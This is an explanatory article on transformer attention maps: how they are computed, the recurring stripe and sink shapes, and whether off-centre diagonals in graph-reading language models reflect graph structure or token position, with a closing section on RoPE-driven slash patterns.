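# Diagonal and off-diagonal patterns in transformer attention maps: do they encode structure or sequence?

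## How attention maps are made and read

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens as input. In a language model the tokens are words or pieces of words; in other transformers they can be patches of an image or short stretches of a genome. Information passes between tokens through an operation called attention. For each token, attention computes a set of weights that determine how much information that token receives from each token in the input. An attention map is a table of these weights, coloured by size.

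Attention maps often show regular stripes. Some are vertical, some run along or beside the main diagonal, and some widen into blocks. Researchers disagree about what the stripes mean. A line just beside the diagonal may reflect only token order, since every token on it attends to its neighbour. It may also reflect a real link between tokens that happen to be adjacent, such as a verb and its subject or two nodes of a graph. The disagreement is sharpest for language models that read graphs written as text, because the same stripe could come from the graph or from the order in which the text lists its parts.

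### From tokens to a row of weights

Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer of the network contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and produce one map each. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains the need for several heads with a sentence about a sleeping brown capybara. "Brown" and "capybara" form an adjective–noun pair, "capybara" and "is" form a subject–verb pair, and separate heads can represent the two relations.

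Inside a head, three learned matrices turn every token's vector into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the token that attends and the key to the token it may attend to. The value holds what the attended token will pass on. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard formulas, here for token i attending to token j:

```
score:    sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d
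weight:   αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)
output:   oᵢ  = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ
```

The score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their dimension d. Without the division, scores would grow with d, and nearly all the weight would go to a single token. The second line is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and makes each attending token's weights sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors.

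As an example, we compute the row for "chased" in the six-token sentence "The old dog chased a cat". Here d is 4 and the query of "chased" is (2, 1, 0, 1). The keys below are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight with causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| old | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
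| dog | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| chased | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| a | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.07 | 0 |
| cat | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.20 | 0 |

The exponentials add up to 36.63, and dividing each by that sum gives the first column of weights. The last column applies the causal mask. Models that generate text from left to right use this mask so that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. This removes "A" and "cat", so the remaining exponentials sum to 26.52 and the weight of "dog" rises from 0.55 to 0.76, although neither its key nor the query has changed.

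If the value vectors of the four visible tokens are (0, 1), (1, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 2), the output for "chased" is about (3.1, 0.3), most of it from "dog". If the value vector of "dog" were (0, 0) instead, "dog" would contribute nothing to the output, but the map would be the same, including the bright cell at 0.76.

### How word order gets in

None of the three formulas includes position. The monograph proves that if a layer has no position information and no mask, shuffling the tokens only reorders the rows and columns of its map in the same way. "Chased" would give "dog" the same weight wherever the two words stood, so a head in such a layer could not pick out the previous token by its position.

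Attention can get information about token order from the causal mask and from position encoding. The causal mask hides more tokens from early positions than from late ones. BERT (2018), a language model that reads text in both directions and has no causal mask, adds a vector for each position to the token's own vector before the first layer. Many newer models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and each key by angles proportional to its position. Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so position affects the attention score only through the difference between the two rotations. As Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put it in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, attention then depends on the relative distance between tokens and not on their absolute positions. The score still depends on the contents of the query and key as well, and researchers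 dispute how far the rotation alone can produce a diagonal.

### Rows attend, columns receive

Below, each row of a map represents an attending token and each column an attended one. Mareček and Rosa (2019) used the same layout in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, with each row summing to one. Colour conventions are less consistent. Their heatmaps run from black for zero to white for one, whereas other authors print large weights dark, so a white stripe in one paper can correspond to a black stripe in another.

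Four idealised heads, all with a causal mask, give these maps for the example sentence. Dots stand for zero, and the columns follow the same order as the rows.

```
         first token    itself         previous       own block
The      1 . . . . .    1 . . . . .    1 . . . . .    1 . . . . .
old      1 . . . . .    . 1 . . . .    1 . . . . .    ½ ½ . . . .
dog      1 . . . . .    . . 1 . . .    . 1 . . . .    ⅓ ⅓ ⅓ . . .
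chased   1 . . . . .    . . . 1 . .    . . 1 . . .    . . . 1 . .
a        1 . . . . .    . . . . 1 .    . . . 1 . .    . . . ½ ½ .
cat      1 . . . . .    . . . . . 1    . . . . 1 .    . . . ⅓ ⅓ ⅓
```

When every token attends to the first token, the map shows a vertical line. When each token attends to itself, the map shows the main diagonal, and when each attends to the previous token, it shows the sub-diagonal at offset 1. In the last map, each token spreads its weight over itself and the earlier tokens in its group. The two groups, "The old dog" and "chased a cat", each form a block that the causal mask reduces to a triangle. BERT has no causal mask, so both blocks would be full squares there.

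*The Geometry of BERT* (Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione, 2025) derives the output of such idealised heads. With the vertical line, every token receives the first token's value vector. With the main diagonal, each token receives its own value vector, and with the sub-diagonal, that of the token before it. With the block, each token receives the average of the value vectors in its group. Real maps usually mix several of these shapes, and their contributions add because the output is a weighted sum. The paper also interprets each shape, calling the vertical line a "directional gate" and the main diagonal an "open gate", but these labels come from one BERT model trained to classify SARS-CoV-2 variants and may not apply to language.

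Some features of a map follow from the arithmetic alone, whatever the model has learned. Under a causal mask, the top-left cell is always one because the first token can attend only to itself. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each unmasked cell in row i a weight of 1/i, so its map fades from top to bottom. Rows must sum to one but columns need not, so a whole column can be bright but a whole row cannot. For the same reason, a head cannot lower all the weights in a row at once. Even when no token in the row is useful, the weight has to go somewhere, and explanations of the vertical line start from this constraint.

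Each layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to the vectors it received. So from the second layer on, the row labeled "chased" corresponds to a vector that already contains information from the other words. Mareček and Rosa gave this as one reason heatmaps may be misleading.

### The recurring shapes

Systematic catalogues go back to 2019, when Mareček and Rosa examined the 96 heads of translation models on a small sample of English, French and German sentences. They found diagonals, parallel diagonals and, in about two thirds of the heads, what they named balustrades. These are short vertical bars along the diagonal, each formed by several neighbouring tokens that attend to the same token. About a fifth of the heads showed no clear pattern. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues sorted BERT's maps into vertical, diagonal, vertical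 plus diagonal, block and heterogeneous types. They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest.

Later work found similar shapes in far larger models. In *MInference 1.0*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied models that accept very long prompts and described three types of pattern: an A-shape, which joins a vertical line at the first tokens to a band along the diagonal; a vertical-slash pattern; and a block-sparse pattern. A head tends to keep its type from prompt to prompt, but the exact lines move. In one test, the 4,096 most attended columns of a 128,000-token map held 96.8% of the attention, but the same columns held only 83.7% on a different prompt. The stripes are still regular enough to save computation. According to the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025), engineers fix in advance how many vertical and diagonal lines each head should have, and the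 model computes attention only for the tokens on those lines.

The table lists the terms used here beside some of the names in the literature. Its two new sources are *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026).

| Shape | Where the large weights lie | Other names |
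|---|---|---|
| Vertical line | One column, in most rows | Attention sink, if the token draws weight whatever its meaning; "re-access" (Yang and colleagues) |
| Main diagonal | Row i, column i | "Diagonal attention" (Súkeník and colleagues) |
| Sub-diagonal at offset Δ | Row i, column i − Δ | "Parallel diagonal" (Mareček and Rosa); "slash" (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Block | Neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns | "Cluster" (Bonino and colleagues) |
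| Scattered points | Single cells that change with the input | "Heterogeneous" (Kovaleva and colleagues); "unpredictable" (Yang and colleagues) |

The term "diagonal head" can refer to different patterns in different papers. Kovaleva and colleagues use "diagonal" for attention to the previous or next token, which appears as lines beside the main diagonal and transfers information between neighbours. Súkeník and colleagues use it for a token's attention to itself, which transfers no information between tokens.

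Labels also depend on a threshold. Súkeník and colleagues count a head as a sink when the first token receives at least 40% of the head's total attention. Cheng and colleagues call a head slash-dominant when its average attention along some sub-diagonal exceeds a chosen threshold. The number of heads that qualify changes with the threshold, so comparisons between papers are rough.

Even so, the plain shapes are common. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, a clear majority of heads show either a first-token sink or a main diagonal, and that heads tend to keep their pattern when the input changes. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), Katzy, Popescu and colleagues studied the StarCoder2 models, which write program code. One prompt yields between 720 and 1,920 maps, so they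 trained an image-recognition network to sort the maps into groups, which included diagonals, vertical lines and squares. When they fed the models random tokens instead of code, few clear shapes remained and the squares disappeared.

This last result seems to conflict with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that sub-diagonals survive on random prompts. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the methods differed. Katzy and colleagues judged a handful of single maps by eye, while Cheng and colleagues averaged over many prompts in heads already known to show slashes, and averaging can reveal a line too faint to see in one map. The disappearance of the squares is more informative, since it suggests that some shapes need meaningful input and others do not.

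### Structural and sequential information

Sequential information describes where tokens are in the input, including how far apart they are. Structural information describes links that don't depend on the order of the input, such as the edges of a graph, the contacts between parts of a molecule, or the dependencies between words in a sentence. In "The old dog chased a cat", "dog" is the subject of "chased" and comes right before it. In "The old dog next door chased a cat", the structural link is the same, but the sequential information has changed because "dog" is now three words before "chased".

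Grammatical structure and word position overlap heavily in ordinary sentences. In "The old dog chased a cat", a grammarian would mark five links: "The" with "dog", "old" with "dog", "dog" with "chased", "a" with "cat", and "cat" with "chased". A head that always attends to the previous token picks out three of the five without using grammar. That score is a positional baseline, the score achieved using only token positions, and a head must exceed it to support a claim that it has found grammar. Kovaleva and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched BERT for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns. Their candidates had diagonal maps, and because related words in English are so often close together, they could not tell grammatical heads from heads that merely attend to a neighbour.

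Graphs raise the same difficulty. A graph must be serialised before a language model can read it, for example as the list "A–B, B–C, C–D". Structure and position are hard to separate in such a list, even though reordering the edges changes the token positions without changing the graph. Each edge puts its two nodes side by side, so a head that attends a fixed distance back will land on many true links.

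The literature offers four readings of the stripes:

- They reflect token order, because position encoding draws them; Cheng and colleagues argue this for sub-diagonals in models with RoPE.
- They mark heads that are doing nothing, or close to it, since a token that attends only to itself or to a sink takes in little or nothing from the rest of the text, as Súkeník and colleagues propose.
- They recover real structure, a view that Mareček and Rosa supported by building phrase trees from the balustrades and comparing them with the output of a grammatical parser.
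- The weights alone cannot show which of these is right: in *Telling BERT's full story* (2020), vertical and diagonal shapes faded once the analysis traced each head's information back to the original input tokens, while blocks in the early layers remained.

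## An unexplained diagonal in models that read graphs

Language models that read graphs can produce an off-centre diagonal whose cause is still unclear. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) named it the skewed line sink in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*. They were studying why language models do worse on graph data than graph neural networks, which pass information only along a graph's links. In a language model, however, each token can draw on every token before it. The researchers expected a model that reads graphs well to favour linked nodes, and they looked for signs of this in its attention maps and in its accuracy on scrambled graphs.

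### How a graph becomes a row of tokens

They followed *LLaGA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a method designed for graphs whose nodes carry text, such as papers with abstracts. A text encoder turns each node's text into a vector, and a small network called the projector converts that vector into one the language model can take as a token. Each node takes up one token, regardless of how long its text is.

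To classify a node, the method samples a tree around it. The node is the centre, a fixed number of its neighbours are the first-order nodes, and a fixed number of each neighbour's neighbours are the second-order nodes. Padding tokens fill any empty slots, so every sequence has the same length and a given slot always has the same place in the tree. Chen and colleagues also attach a vector to each token. This vector is computed from the tree's shape, so it is the same for a given slot in every sample. They train only the projector and leave the language model unchanged.

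Guan and colleagues used Meta's open model Llama-2-7B. Each prompt contained a centre node, its eight neighbours and eight neighbours for each of those, giving 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 node tokens, with a short plain-text question around them. The model had to classify the centre node, and the task was repeated on four datasets.

| Dataset | Nodes and links | What the model predicts | Links per node |
|---|---|---|---|
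| WikiCS | Computer science articles that refer to each other | Topic (10 classes) | 36.9 |
| PubMed | Medical papers that cite each other | Topic (3 classes) | 4.5 |
| Amazon-Ratings | Products that customers often buy together | Average rating (5 classes) | 7.6 |
| Roman-Empire | Words of an article with a grammatical dependency between them | Syntactic role (18 classes) | 2.9 |

LLaGA lists the tree level by level. The illustration in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective* instead puts each first-order node directly before its own children. With three slots per node in place of eight, and dots for padding, it looks like this:

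```
padded:     A    B K · ·    C E F ·    D H I J
shuffled:   A    C · E F    B · K ·    D J H I
```

The researchers padded the sequences to the same length and shuffled them so that no node was always in the same slot. But the shuffle does not separate position from structure, because every child is still within a few places of its parent. The layout alone therefore determines where true links would appear in the attention map.

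### The two patterns in the heatmaps

The full heatmap is 73 by 73, and each cell is the mean over all heads and layers. Guan and colleagues saw two patterns in most of their datasets. One was the familiar attention sink, and they found no topological or sequential significance in the positions of the bright columns.

The other was the diagonal. Lines near the main diagonal tend to be bright, which the researchers attribute to nodes attending to their neighbours. But in some maps, one diagonal was clearly brighter than those on either side. They showed this in four close-ups from Amazon-Ratings. Each covers a first-order node and its eight children, where the tree's links would fill the first column, not a diagonal.

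*Attention Mechanisms Perspective* suggests that the model may be learning "unexpected spatial patterns or path dependencies", possibly because of inherent properties of the graph. It gives the line a new name because the line did not look like simple adjacency. Later, the paper treats the line as a fault, saying that sinks and skewed lines both disturb how attention is allocated between nodes and keep the model from using the graph. Its lay summary gives only this second interpretation.

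The two readings are hard to reconcile. A line that follows paths through the graph would carry structural information, which a model that reads graphs ought to have. If the line is interference, removing it should raise accuracy, but the paper has no experiment that removes only the line. The researchers considered the pattern specific to graphs because they did not see it in attention between text tokens. However, those tokens came from one short question template per dataset. Cheng and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both found off-centre diagonals in ordinary prompts, so an off-centre diagonal does not by itself show that the input is a graph.

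Averaging makes the line harder to interpret because a few heads with a strong preference for the diagonal can produce the same average as a slight preference shared by all the heads. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 maps per input, and the colour scale of the full WikiCS heatmap ends at 0.025. If the scale shows plain averages, about 26 heads that put all their weight on one diagonal could reach that value alone. That would suggest a few specialised heads, which researchers could switch off and test, while a slight preference across all the heads would suggest a general bias of the model.

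Guan and colleagues also added up how much attention each node receives. They expected the centre node to receive the most, since the question is about it, but node tokens gave it far less attention than they gave other nodes. Attention from text tokens was closer to the expected pattern, with peaks at the first-order nodes. Training also changed how attention was distributed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions before and after training, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.031 for node tokens and 0.004 for text tokens on WikiCS, and 0.011 and 0.007 on Amazon-Ratings. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to relate text to nodes but not nodes to each other.

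### What happens when the graph is scrambled

Guan and colleagues scrambled the graphs at four levels to find out whether the model used the links. Levels I and II rearrange the same set of nodes. At level II, for example, the researchers swapped two random nodes ten times. Levels III and IV disrupt the graphs more. At level IV, nodes from different samples in the same batch change places, so a centre can end up with the neighbours of an unrelated node. The table gives the share of centres that Llama-2-7B classified correctly.

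| Dataset | Real graph | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS | 0.786 | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.767 | 0.708 |
| PubMed | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 0.449 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.391 |
| Roman-Empire | 0.809 | 0.792 | 0.791 | 0.629 | 0.578 |

Rearranging the nodes made no difference to scores on WikiCS or PubMed and lowered them by less than two points on Roman-Empire. The stronger disruptions lowered scores by eight points on WikiCS and 23 on Roman-Empire. Rewording the question changed the scores but not the overall trend. The researchers concluded that the model used link information on Roman-Empire but on few of the other datasets.

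Their appendix reports how much attention each of the eight neighbours paid to the centre under the same disruptions. These are the averages for Roman-Empire:

| Neighbour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real graph | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Level IV | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

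The two rows are identical to three decimal places, even though accuracy fell from 0.809 to 0.578 between them. Average attention on WikiCS and Amazon-Ratings is also nearly the same for real and scrambled graphs, falling from about 0.017 at the first neighbour to 0.004 at the eighth. The largest exception is level III on Roman-Empire, where attention to the seventh neighbour drops from 0.011 to 0.006.

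The causal mask alone cannot explain such a steep decline. Because more than 35 words of the question come before the centre, evenly spread attention would fall by less than a fifth from the first neighbour to the eighth, but the measured values fall by at least three quarters. The decline depends on the neighbour's position in the sequence and hardly at all on which node is there, which supports the reading that attention reflects token order.

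The model still seems to have used the neighbours, because the wrong ones ruined its answers on Roman-Empire. Averaged attention can miss structure that a model uses, and it could have done so here for several reasons. Scrambling changes the value vectors, and so what each token receives, even where the attention weights stay the same. The standard deviations are also about as large as the averages (0.021 for an average of 0.023 at the first neighbour), so individual cases may differ widely. The table also measures attention in a direction that may matter little for the answer. The centre comes first in the sequence, so the causal mask prevents it from attending to its neighbours. Information from the neighbours has to reach the answer through later tokens, such as the words of the question after the node sequence, and the table does not cover those tokens.

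Padding may flatten the averages further. A word in Roman-Empire has 2.9 links on average. In an average sample, at least five of the eight first-order slots therefore hold padding, as do all the slots below them. If the averages include padding, much of each row covers tokens that are the same in real and scrambled graphs.

### Whether stable accuracy means that links go unused

Guan and colleagues took the small losses at levels I and II as evidence that language models fail to use connectivity. But these levels keep the same nodes. If a paper's topic is clear from its own abstract and a few related abstracts, a model can identify it without the citation links. Stable accuracy would then show only that the set of nodes is enough for the task.

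Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, tested this possibility more directly. They gave Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama, either LLaGA's structured sequence, an unordered sample of the centre's neighbours, or the centre alone. Over six datasets, node classification accuracy averaged 69.5% with the structured sequence, 74.5% with the unordered neighbours and 75.3% with the centre alone. On PubMed, one of Guan and colleagues' datasets, the centre alone reached 94.8% and the structured sequence 92.6%. Even for predicting whether two nodes share a link, the unordered sample did slightly better on average, at 83.9% against 81.8% for the structured sequence. Xu and colleagues concluded that language models often treat a graph as an unordered set.

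The two studies disagree on Roman-Empire. Xu and colleagues reached 48.6% with the structured sequence and 62.2% with the centre alone, so including the neighbours lowered the score. Guan and colleagues reached 80.9% with the same kind of sequence, including when they used Vicuna. The two teams prepared and trained their models differently, and the gap is too large to compare their figures closely. Still, Guan and colleagues' scores under heavy scrambling (62.9% and 57.8%) are close to Xu and colleagues' score for the centre alone, which may be because a model relies on the word itself when its neighbours are useless.

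Whether text is enough also depends on the dataset. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (2025) reports that a language model given only the text came close to models that also had the graph on Arxiv, a network of papers, and on three datasets of retail products. On the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer, the text-only model did poorly and the graph alone was enough. This division is uncertain, however, because Xu and colleagues' model reached 85.4% on Cora from the centre alone.

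Guan and colleagues answer this objection by comparing the language models with graph neural networks, which in their account do better because they send information along fixed links. They give no figures, but an earlier study partly fills the gap. *Can LLMs Effectively Leverage Graph Structural Information through Prompts in Text-Attributed Graphs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described citation networks in plain English to ChatGPT and Llama-2-7B and randomly reattached second-order nodes to first-order ones, much as in levels I and II. The language models lost notably less accuracy than graph neural networks did. Huang and colleagues inferred that language models process such prompts as paragraphs of context, and that neighbours help mainly by supplying phrases related to the right label.

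The comparison shows that the two kinds of model work differently, but not that the language model lacks something it needs. A graph neural network has to combine nodes along whatever links it receives, so false links hurt its performance even on a task that can be done without links. Xu and colleagues cite work by Bechler-Speicher and colleagues in which such networks relied too heavily on irrelevant structure. Showing that a language model cannot use links would require a task that cannot be solved from the node set alone.

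In *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, the Amazon-Ratings results are weak evidence that the models used the arrangement of the nodes, because accuracy fell at a different level for each model. Llama-2-7B lost five points at level I, where only the arrangement had changed. Llama 3 held steady at level I (0.452) and dropped to 0.399 at level II. Vicuna scored 0.454 on the real graphs, 0.454 at level I and 0.450 at level II, and dropped only at level III, to 0.414. The small loss on Roman-Empire is the best evidence in the experiment that the arrangement carried some information for the models, because all three lost about two points at level II.

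### Hiding nodes from one another

In a further experiment, Guan and colleagues let nodes attend to each other only if they were at most k links apart in the tree. A limit of k = 1 restricts each node to its direct neighbours, as in a graph neural network, while k = 4 covers the whole tree. They tested each limit with the usual causal mask (one-way) and with that mask removed among the nodes (two-way). An ordinary language model corresponds to k = 4, one-way.

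| Dataset | Ordinary setting | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS | 77.5% | 78.9% (k = 2, one-way) | 67.8% (k = 4, two-way) |
| PubMed | 82.9% | 83.4% (k = 3, one-way) | 79.8% (k = 1, two-way) |
| Amazon-Ratings | 45.2% | 46.2% (k = 1, two-way) | 43.8% (k = 4, two-way) |
| Roman-Empire | 80.7% | 83.1% (k = 1, one-way) | 80.7% (k = 4, one-way) |

Restricting the view helped on every dataset, by at most 2.4 points, but no single limit was best on all of them. The researchers recommend training with an intermediate view, then switching to the full view when using the model. Their results on WikiCS support this only for k = 3. Training at k = 3 gave 77.8% after the switch, compared with 77.5% for a model trained with the full view. Training at k = 2 gave 75.0%.

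Two children of the same parent are two links apart, so k = 1 hides them from each other and erases any diagonal between them. When the researchers trained a model on WikiCS with the full view and imposed k = 1 only at test time, accuracy went from 77.5% to 77.9%, a change about as large as the variation between runs. The model evidently did not need a diagonal among siblings to classify these articles. Such a diagonal could not have been doing much harm either, unless the mask also removed something useful that offset the gain. The model's best result was 78.4%, at k = 3, so the attention that the k = 3 mask removed had been lowering its accuracy by about one point in total.

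### Sinks at graph tokens

Researchers have studied the vertical lines more closely than the diagonal. In *When Graph Tokens Sink* (June 2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues examined two models, LLaGA and TEA-GLM. LLaGA used ten neighbours per node, which gave it 111 node tokens. TEA-GLM runs a graph neural network over the neighbourhood and passes the result to the language model as five tokens. Their tests used the citation networks Arxiv, Cora and PubMed.

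Zhang and colleagues identified sinks from the vectors inside the model, rather than from attention as is usual. They counted a graph token as a sink if its vector had an unusually large value (at least 15 after normalisation) in one of a few particular dimensions. In ordinary language models, tokens with such extreme values often receive a great deal of attention, and explanations of why sinks form draw on both the extreme values and the high attention.

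In these graph models, the sinks were not always the tokens that received the most attention. TEA-GLM's sinks were mostly the first two of its five tokens, but the last three tended to receive more attention from the text. LLaGA's attention formed narrow vertical bands at fixed positions across the layers, and these bands only partly overlapped with the sinks. LLaGA's two strongest sinks were padding on every dataset, and the centre node was never a sink. Padding received more attention from the text in samples with fewer real nodes.

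The team then changed the input to see whether the sinks mattered. They removed the two strongest sinks, or two other graph tokens chosen at random, or swapped two sinks with two other tokens. For LLaGA's classification of nodes, accuracy in per cent was:

| Change to the input | Arxiv | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 88.4 | 94.6 |
| Two strongest sinks removed | 77.0 | 88.0 | 95.0 |
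| Two random other tokens removed | 74.4 | 80.5 | 89.2 |
| Two sinks swapped with two others | 76.6 | 87.7 | 94.1 |

Removing the strongest sinks had almost no effect, while removing two ordinary tokens out of more than a hundred lowered scores by up to eight points. The swap also did little harm, although it broke the match between slots and places in the tree. Which nodes are present therefore matters more than where they are placed, which agrees with the small losses at Guan and colleagues' levels I and II. When the team removed every sink from LLaGA's input, new ones appeared at positions scattered across the sequence, so the extreme values do not depend on any particular node.

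The evidence is weaker elsewhere. TEA-GLM had no training on Cora and scored 13.3% there, about the same as guessing among seven classes, so removing tokens could hardly make it worse. For link prediction, the two kinds of removal had similar effects on LLaGA. Moving all its sinks to the front of the sequence lowered its score by 1.6 to 1.8 points on each of the three datasets. Zhang and colleagues saw little consistent effect from repositioning, but the similar losses on all three datasets suggest that order matters somewhat more for link prediction.

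These results suggest that padding may cause some of the vertical lines in Guan and colleagues' maps, since their inputs contained padding too. Padding in fixed slots cannot fully explain the lines, because Guan and colleagues shuffled it. Zhang and colleagues measured attention from text to nodes, but the skewed diagonal appears in attention between nodes, so it still has no tested explanation. A model that reads a graph as a written list of edges may behave differently, and *SLASH the Sink* (2026) describes a sawtooth pattern in that setting that does match the graph.

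## The view that position encoding draws the diagonals

Off-centre diagonals also appear when the prompt contains no graph. The most detailed explanation is that position encoding produces them. Cheng and colleagues, who presented this explanation at ICML in 2026, found attention heads in which all tokens have nearly the same query and nearly the same key. In such a head, the score for a pair of tokens depends mainly on the rotation that RoPE applies, which is set by the distance between them, so all pairs at the same distance get about the same score. If one distance scores much higher than the rest, those pairs form a diagonal line on the map.

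### How a sum of cosines makes a line

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. Every pair has its own frequency θ, the angle by which the arrow turns per token. The query at position i has therefore turned by iθ and the key at position j by jθ. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so each pair adds one cosine to the score:

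```
score:  sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Aₘ cos(θₘ(i − j) + φₘ)
```

Here Aₘ is the product of the lengths of the query and key arrows, divided by √d, and φₘ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation. The formula holds for every head with RoPE, but in most heads Aₘ and φₘ vary from token to token. When all the queries are alike and all the keys are alike, Aₘ and φₘ are constant, so the score depends only on i − j and is the same along each diagonal.

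Suppose a head has three pairs that turn by 90°, 30° and 10° per token. Each pair has A = 2, and the angles φ are −90°, −30° and −10°, so all three cosines peak at a distance of 1. The weights below are for a token that can attend to itself and the 13 tokens before it.

| Distance | 90° pair | 30° pair | 10° pair | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.97 | 3.70 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6.00 | 0.76 |
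| 2 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.97 | 3.70 | 0.08 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 1.53 | 2.53 | 0.02 |
| 7 | −2 | −2 | 1 | −3.00 | 0.00 |
| 13 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3.00 | 0.04 |

Each row of the map repeats this pattern, shifted one token from the row above, which produces a bright sub-diagonal at offset 1 and faint lines at offsets 5 and 13, where the faster pairs peak again. The 90° pair keeps the main line narrow. Without it, the scores at distances 0, 1 and 2 would be 3.70, 4.00 and 3.70, and the line would blur into a band. Setting φ to −180°, −60° and −20° would move the line to offset 2.

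Cheng and colleagues overstate the role of RoPE when they write that the frequencies entirely determine the line. All the heads in the example could have the same three frequencies and still have lines at different offsets, because A and φ come from the learned query and key matrices. RoPE makes it easy for a head to favour a fixed distance, but training determines which distance, if any, the head favours.

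### Measuring a line

To find slash-dominant heads, the researchers gave each sub-diagonal a slash score, its average attention weight:

```
slash score at Δ = average over prompts of  1/(N − Δ) · Σᵢ αᵢ,ᵢ₋Δ    (i from Δ + 1 to N)
```

N is the number of tokens in the prompt. They computed the score for Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a collection of long documents with questions, and cut each prompt to 6,000 tokens. They left out attention involving the first four positions, because early tokens often act as sinks and would distort the average. They set the threshold for a slash-dominant head at 0.1.

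All three models have such heads at offsets from 0 to 4, and the number of heads falls quickly as the offset grows. The lists for Llama3-8B contain 61 heads at offset 0, 50 at offset 1, seven at offset 2 and one each at offsets 3 and 4. Some heads appear more than once, but together the lists cover about a tenth of the model's 1,024 heads.

Whether a score is high depends on what a head that spreads its attention evenly would get. Averaging its weights of 1/i along a sub-diagonal of a 6,000-token map gives the uniform baseline:

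| Offset | Uniform baseline | Threshold used | Threshold ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0015 | 0.1 | 65 |
| 1 | 0.0014 | 0.1 | 72 |
| 500 | 0.00045 | 0.001 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.00036 | 0.001 | 2.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.00023 | 0.001 | 4.3 |

Leaving out the first four positions lowers the two values near the diagonal to about 0.0012 and hardly affects the others. The short-range lines are therefore far above what evenly spread attention could produce.

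The evidence for long-range lines is weaker. Cheng and colleagues also looked for lines at offsets from 500 to 5,000, using a threshold of 0.001, which they described as five times the uniform level. They took that level to be 1/5,000, but this estimate ignores the causal mask, which gives earlier tokens fewer positions to attend to and so raises the average. At offset 1,000, the threshold is less than three times the corrected baseline. A line that just reaches the threshold also carries only 0.1% of each token's attention.

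### What happens on random tokens

The most direct evidence that these lines come from position is that they survive when the text makes no sense. The researchers built 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens by drawing each token at random from the model's vocabulary, then recomputed the scores. Some of the results were:

| Model | Layer, head | Offset | Documents | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0, 7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.999 |
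| Gemma-7B | 13, 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.752 |
| Llama3-8B | 14, 26 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.701 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13, 13 | 1 | 0.664 | 0.904 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0, 5 | 2 | 0.192 | 0.100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6, 15 | 4 | 0.114 | 0.049 |

Most of the heads kept at least half their score on random tokens, and many scored higher on them than on documents. Grammar and meaning can't have produced these lines, since random prompts contain neither. But content still matters in some of these heads. If their queries and keys were constant, the score would be the same on both kinds of prompt. The score of head 3 in layer 13 of Gemma-7B more than doubled on random tokens, probably because real text contains tokens that draw attention away from the line.

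For the long-range lines, the test gives mixed results:

| Model | Layer, head | Offset | Uniform baseline | Documents | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0, 30 | 685 | 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 0.0006 |
| Llama3-8B | 1, 18 | 3,827 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0080 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3, 24 | 3,713 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
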